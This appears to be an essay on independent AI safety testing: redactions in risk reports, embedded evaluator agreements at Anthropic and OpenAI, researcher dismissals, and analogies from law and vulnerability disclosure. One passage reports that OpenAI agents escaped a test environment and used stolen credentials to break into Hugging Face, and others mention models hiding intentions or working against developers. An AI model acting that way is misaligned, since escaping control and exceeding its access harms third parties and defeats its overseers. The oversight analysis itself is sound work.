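METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four tests:

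- What kinds of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Were its stated reasons sound?
- Did the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's?
- Did any of them affect METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed fairly small amounts of text about how it trained its models and filtered their training data, how the models differed, and the state of its internal research. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. METR found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked every one.

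Some of the removed material mattered to METR's assessment, particularly an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR recommended summarising it, and Anthropic added a statement that it had shared the estimate with METR. But METR could not directly verify the figure, so on that point it was repeating the company's claim.

The review also changed the report in ways that readers could not have seen from the conclusion alone. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's draft review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant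 problems and nine minor ones.

METR has also used private evidence to criticise a developer. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both of its reviews with a list of the differences.

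### Embedded testers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until late 2026, developers could usually stop a tester from publishing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) stated that the company reviewed and approved testers' publications to protect confidential information and check accuracy. It included extracts from OpenAI's contracts with testers, and one clause made both the tester's own work and the contract's terms confidential. A tester bound by that clause could not have told readers what conditions it had accepted.

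Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could similarly veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In September 2026 both companies promised outsiders much deeper access, partly in response to an incident disclosed in July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

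Anthropic moved first, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company has no veto over their analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

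A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor training. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask for a delay in publishing them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before testers published them, much as software companies do.

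| Tester | What it sees | Who can redact | Who can delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as an employee would | Anthropic | No right reported | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, by request | None over whole reports; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
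| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI | OpenAI, by request | None reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI | OpenAI, by request | No results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI | OpenAI, by request | None reported |

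Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publicly explain its working conditions and limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, which let Apollo report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

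Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted or declined. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive all the findings, unredacted. But Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, so if it found that one was dangerous, it could tell the committee but not the public.

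Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded testing, that testers can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

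Anthropic's agreement gives METR more access, but the first result published under it still omits important evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from that evidence, but readers cannot check this because they cannot see it.

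### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside testers learn a lot from employees, who know which questions to ask. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report, it wanted to interview staff who had not seen the company's written answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

Talking to a tester can lead to a dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

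The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

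Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the messages in question. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to a tester can still break a rule about what to send, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. Either way, an employee who doesn't know what might get them fired will probably tell a tester less. OpenAI's approved list could reassure the people on it, but it also lets the company choose who talks to testers.

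### When a bare conclusion deserves belief

Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the tester and the terms it worked under. The most useful term is probably the right to report that something is missing. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said the removals had not affected the conclusions. Readers have good reason to trust the GPT-5 report more than METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but they know this only because METR was able to describe the redactions in both.

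A veto does more damage than redaction, because it also weakens the favourable reports that get through. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and testers judge them correctly nine times in ten. If a single tester always publishes, a verdict of "safe" is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the developer hires three testers and releases only a favourable report. A dangerous model would get at least one with a probability of:

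1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

A safe model would almost always get at least one "safe" verdict, so a published verdict of "safe" would be right only about 79% of the time. With ten testers, the figure falls to 61%. The calculation assumes that the testers make their mistakes independently, but the problem is general. Readers need to know about every test a developer commissioned, including any it suppressed.

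Payment can affect a tester's independence, but a tester who refuses it may still depend on the developer. In its 2025 terms, OpenAI offered to pay all its testers and promised that payment never depended on results. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so losing a developer's goodwill probably wouldn't threaten its finances. But METR also relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them. A developer could punish a tester for an unwelcome report by not inviting it back, whether or not the developer had paid for the work.

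Other ties between evaluators and companies can be harder to see. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. It has also chosen Accenture, a consulting firm and commercial partner, as an evaluator. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contract job for OpenAI, since the main audience for the work is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. These ties are a reason to give Goodfire's general reassurances less weight than a critical finding, though Goodfire may well be right about what it finds.

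A true conclusion can be nearly useless if its scope is too narrow. A tester who examines one training run can honestly report no sign of sabotage in it, and a careless reader may take this to mean the company's models are safe. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI's limits on access might leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. The correct conclusion would then be that Apollo could not tell, which it has the right to publish.

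Comparing several companies at once makes it less likely that one of them will choose a question that suits it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR sent each company a private report before publishing a joint one. Each company had to approve what METR disclosed about it, but METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

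A tester who holds several companies' secrets is also a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not access anything sensitive. Testers, like government agencies, can reduce this risk by leaving the most dangerous material with the developer.

AI testers could borrow more from clinical trials. Before an assessment starts, the tester and the developer could publish the question, the result that would trigger a warning and the date of the report. They could also agree when the removed evidence will become public. In one of the contract extracts OpenAI published in 2025, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets. Much of the evidence Anthropic removed in October might fall under that exception, but information that could help a competitor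 today may be worth little in two years. A tester could then publish it so other experts could check the original judgement.

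## Who answers for a sealed finding

An outside tester can publish a conclusion while the developer keeps the evidence. If the product later hurts someone, people will ask what the developer knew and why it did nothing. Nobody can fairly blame a company for a danger it had no reason to suspect, but a company that suspected one and arranged not to find out is harder to excuse.

### The copied deep fryer

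In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a manufacturer in Hong Kong, to supply it with deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its looks. It then hired a lawyer to check for American patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

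SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging American shops to infringe its patent, which is unlawful only if the defendant knows about the infringement. Pentalpha said it hadn't known that the patent existed. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the US Supreme Court ruled against it by eight votes to one, on the ground that it had been wilfully blind. The judgment, which FindLaw reproduces, sets two requirements for wilful blindness:

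- The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Wilful blindness is a stricter test than recklessness or negligence because it requires that a person did something to stay ignorant. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, and a negligent person should have noticed the risk but didn't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the court had never before accepted wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and the ruling could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge.

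Pentalpha had a favourable opinion from an outside expert, but it didn't help because Pentalpha had withheld the most important fact from the expert. An AI company with a favourable report from testers could face the same objection if it suspected its model was dangerous and gave them a weakened version so that they would find nothing.

### Three contracts with a locksmith

Suppose the diary company strongly suspects that children can open its new lock, and hires a locksmith to find out. It could sign any of three contracts with her.

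Under the first contract, the company receives her full report and keeps it secret, so it knows about any fault she found. Locking the report in one engineer's safe would make little difference, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. If the company keeps selling a faulty lock without a warning, it can't use the seal as an excuse.

Under the second arrangement, the locksmith tells the company only whether the lock is safe. If she says it isn't, the company learns that children can open the lock but not how, which is enough reason to stop selling it. The verdict is less useful if the company wants to repair the lock, so the contract should let an engineer get the details. A narrow question can still produce a misleading verdict, for instance if the company asks only whether a child can open the lock in ten seconds.

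Under the third, the locksmith leaves her report with a notary, who stores it unread, and nobody has to act on it. The company has paid for the report and arranged not to learn what it says, which meets both parts of the Supreme Court's test. If the company had thought a fault unlikely, it would not meet the test, but the diaries' owners would be no safer.

The first contract meets a duty to inquire, and so does the second if the company can act on the verdict. The third does not, because the report stays with the notary and the company never learns of a fault. A small change would fix this by requiring the notary to send any bad report to a consumer regulator with the power to order a recall. The company would still not know about the fault, but the regulator would, and it could protect the owners.

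*Global-Tech* doesn't itself require anyone to investigate a product. That duty has to come from safety laws, contracts or ordinary morality. The case shows when a court may reject ignorance as an excuse.

### Good reasons for not knowing

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented in *Global-Tech*, wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge", since a person can think something probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy, and asked whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in court is as bad as one who knowingly presents the lie.

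Kennedy cited Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), which argues that a good reason for staying ignorant can reduce a person's blame. A defence lawyer, for example, may need some ignorance to represent a client properly. This is the best argument for giving a company only a verdict. Everyone who learns a dangerous method might leak it, so managers can have a reason to avoid the details other than escaping blame.

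The best reply comes from David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), which Kennedy also cited. Luban contrasts an ostrich, who hides from a fact because it would force a hard choice, with a fox, who has already decided to go ahead and wants an excuse ready. He considers the fox at least as guilty as someone who knows. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) argues that people can also deserve blame for the earlier decision not to find out. On that view, the diary company does wrong when it signs the third contract, even if the lock turns out to be sound.

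A company that seals a finding about its own product can always claim to have a good reason. Outsiders can judge that claim by whether the company lets anyone else act on the finding. If it wants to keep a dangerous method away from its own staff, it loses little by giving the report to a regulator. A company that wants an excuse to keep selling the product will resist, because a recall costs the same whoever orders it. A company that sincerely distrusts the regulator's security should propose another recipient.

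### Tobacco research in the lawyers' files

American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and many documents prepared for lawsuits. Cigarette companies exploited this to hide research on their own products. In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the main American cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. She found that lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted their papers, destroyed documents and made baseless claims of confidentiality.

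Philip Morris also bought a laboratory in Cologne in 1971, after a senior scientist recommended it as a place for research the company was reluctant to do at home. An outside scientist coordinated the work, which helped keep awkward results out of the company's American files. This was worse than wilful blindness, because people at the companies knew that smoking was dangerous and arranged the paperwork so that nobody could prove it.

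The protection for lawyers' files doesn't extend to communications that further a crime or fraud. In 1998, a judge in Minnesota ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents after a court-appointed lawyer had examined samples of the industry's confidential files. Kessler later ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they fought over the wording for so long that the first advertisements didn't appear until November 2017.

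### The Capital One report

In 2019 the American bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had obtained data on 106 million people who had applied for its products. Its lawyers brought in the security firm Mandiant to find out what had happened. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank tried to keep it out of court by arguing that the firm had prepared it for the lawsuit, though the investigation was an ordinary one.

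On 26 May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over the report. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*, the judge concluded that Mandiant would have written the same report even if no one had expected a lawsuit. Capital One had hired the firm in 2015 for such emergencies, and Hutnik (2020) notes that the lawyers' new agreement with Mandiant called for the same analysis. The National Law Review reported that a second judge upheld the order on 25 June.

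The bank had also given the report to its board, four regulators and its accountants. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that sharing the report did not automatically end its protection, but helped convince the court that it served business and regulatory purposes.

The ruling makes it harder to hide a safety report by sending it through a lawyer. It also gives companies a reason to show such reports to fewer people, which may leave out those who could repair the fault. Lawmakers could avoid this with a rule that sharing a report with a regulator or a repair team never counts against its protection. Customers could still demand the underlying facts.

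### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A cigarette company would rather its product were harmless, but an intelligence agency may be glad to find a software flaw because it can use the flaw to get into other people's computers. In 2010 the US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report to the software's makers. It kept the process itself secret until 2014.

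Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw. An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to respond. If they disagree, a review board votes. All of the board's members come from the government, including the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.

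If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, much as agencies do with patent secrecy orders. The board must decide again within one business day if it learns that criminals or hostile states are using the flaw. It can also choose something in between, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how the government uses the flaw.

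Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that officials consider, among other things, how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do if nobody repairs it, and how badly the government needs the intelligence. A revised charter in 2017 favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that officials can judge the harm well, because even software makers often don't know how many other products contain their code.

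Some flaws never reach the board. Agencies don't have to submit those they buy under a confidentiality agreement or receive from a foreign government under certain arrangements. The agencies also ignored the process at first. Daniel told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and it did so internally.

### What the published count leaves out

The only official count so far covers fiscal 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws. It had considered 29 of them for the first time and had withheld the other ten in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 have been patched.

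The office gave no figure for flaws the government kept. An NSA director once put the share it disclosed at 91%, according to Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. The published count of 39 disclosures in 2023 could mean that the board kept four of about 43 flaws, if that rate still held, or 39 of 78, if it disclosed only half. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who released the document, complained that the public also can't see how often agencies that want to use a flaw outvote those that want it repaired.

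How long the government keeps a flaw matters because other people may find it too. In the private collection that RAND studied, flaws generally lasted seven years or more, according to Zero Day. If outsiders found them at a constant rate that reached RAND's 40% after 14 years, the share found after seven years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.40)^(7 ÷ 14) ≈ 23%

If outsiders instead found 12.7% of flaws each year, roughly the rate Herr and colleagues estimated for popular software, the share would be 61%. AI has probably raised both figures. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that confidentiality now protects much less than it did. In *After the Flood*, Columbia University researcher Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) call for changes to the government's process because AI is uncovering so many flaws.

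AI also makes it easier for an agency to replace a flaw it discloses. That should make agencies more willing to disclose flaws, although they might instead keep more of them.

### EternalBlue

Sometime before 2014, the US government discovered a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes a Washington Post report in which former employees compared using the tool to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. Others thought that would amount to disarmament, and the NSA kept the flaw secret.

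A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then got hold of the tool. Once the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. But officials did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their computers and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The health service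 cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption could have been worse if a security researcher hadn't found a way to stop the program that evening.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). He wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an interest in drawing attention away from its own faulty software, but the comparison is fair in one respect, because the people whose computers were at risk had no say in whether the NSA kept the flaw.

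The NSA can answer that it warned Microsoft in time for a patch, which came out 59 days before the attack. Many organisations didn't install it. The National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation in England had unpatched or outdated Windows systems, though officials had sent urgent alerts in March and April. Before the attack, inspectors had checked security at 88 trusts and none had passed, but the inspectors' agency had no power to make the trusts improve.

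The hospitals share the blame, but the NSA gave its warning only after it had lost control of the tool. By then, its secrecy had left everyone else exposed for more than three years. The National Audit Office could investigate the hospitals but had no authority over the NSA.

Theft is also a different danger from rediscovery, because a thief can take many of the flaws an agency holds at once, while a researcher who rediscovers one ends the agency's advantage only with that flaw. A board that considers each flaw separately may decide every time that the risk of keeping one more is small, and still build up a collection whose theft would be disastrous.

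### Five safeguards

People have tried or proposed several ways to stop holders from misusing secrecy.

| Safeguard | An example | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The 30- and 45-day deadlines that Anthropic has set for software flaws | Officials or companies extending secrecy out of habit | The date may come before anyone can repair the danger |
| Second holder | IBBIS, which keeps the data on redesigned toxins | The first holder losing the finding, destroying it or denying that it exists | Thieves have another place to look |
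| Inspector with access | METR's team inside Anthropic | The holder misdescribing the finding or hiding embarrassments behind the seal | The inspector may see only what the holder chooses, or have no power to act |
| Protected whistleblowing | California's SB 53, which protects some AI safety staff | The holder keeping a finding from the inspector | Employees may not know about the finding, or may fear for their careers anyway |
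| Published counts | The yearly figures for patent secrecy orders | A stockpile growing without anyone noticing | Readers can't tell a minor finding from a disastrous one |

A fixed end date would have made the most difference to EternalBlue. If the NSA had been allowed to keep the flaw for at most two years, Microsoft would have heard about it by the end of 2015, more than 14 months before it released the patch. Some hospitals would still have failed to install the patch, but fewer computers would have been vulnerable to the attack. The NSA would have lost a valuable source of intelligence, though outsiders can't judge how valuable. An outside reviewer could approve extensions to the deadline.

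For a danger that nobody can fix, such as a method of making a virus more dangerous, the date could instead trigger a review by someone other than the holder, and the reviewer could keep the method secret.

Giving a second holder a copy of EternalBlue would have helped only if that holder had the power to tell Microsoft about the flaw and a reason to do so. An agency responsible for protecting hospitals has such a reason. The review board includes defensive agencies, but they can be outvoted. One remedy would be to let them appeal to an independent judge when a flaw threatens essential services.

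Inspectors need authority like that of a drug trial's monitoring board, which can recommend stopping the trial. The congressional intelligence committees have less influence. They receive a classified report on the process, but Wyden's office told Zero Day that even this doesn't allow proper oversight. An inspector who could see the NSA's collection might have asked how well the agency was guarding it.

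An inspector also needs to hear from employees. The former NSA staff who described the debate over EternalBlue spoke anonymously, and only after the attack. A paralegal named Merrell Williams secretly copied thousands of pages of files from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson while working for its lawyers. Brown & Williamson took him to court, but the documents reached newspapers and Congress in 1994 and helped show what the company had known.

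Publishing those papers did little harm because they exposed a deception, but publishing EternalBlue was a disaster. A law that protected employees who gave dangerous findings to anyone they chose would risk the unilateralist's curse. SB 53 avoids this by protecting reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, without giving employees a general right to go to the press. This approach works only if the officials who receive a report understand it and can act on it.

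Publishing counts is the easiest safeguard, but the government has published too few to show how long flaws stay secret. It would need to report how many it held at the start of the year, how many it added and how many it released. In 2023 it released ten that it had kept in earlier years. That would be half of its collection if it started the year with 20, but only 2% if it started with 500. At 2% a year, the average flaw would stay secret for 50 years unless someone else found it first.
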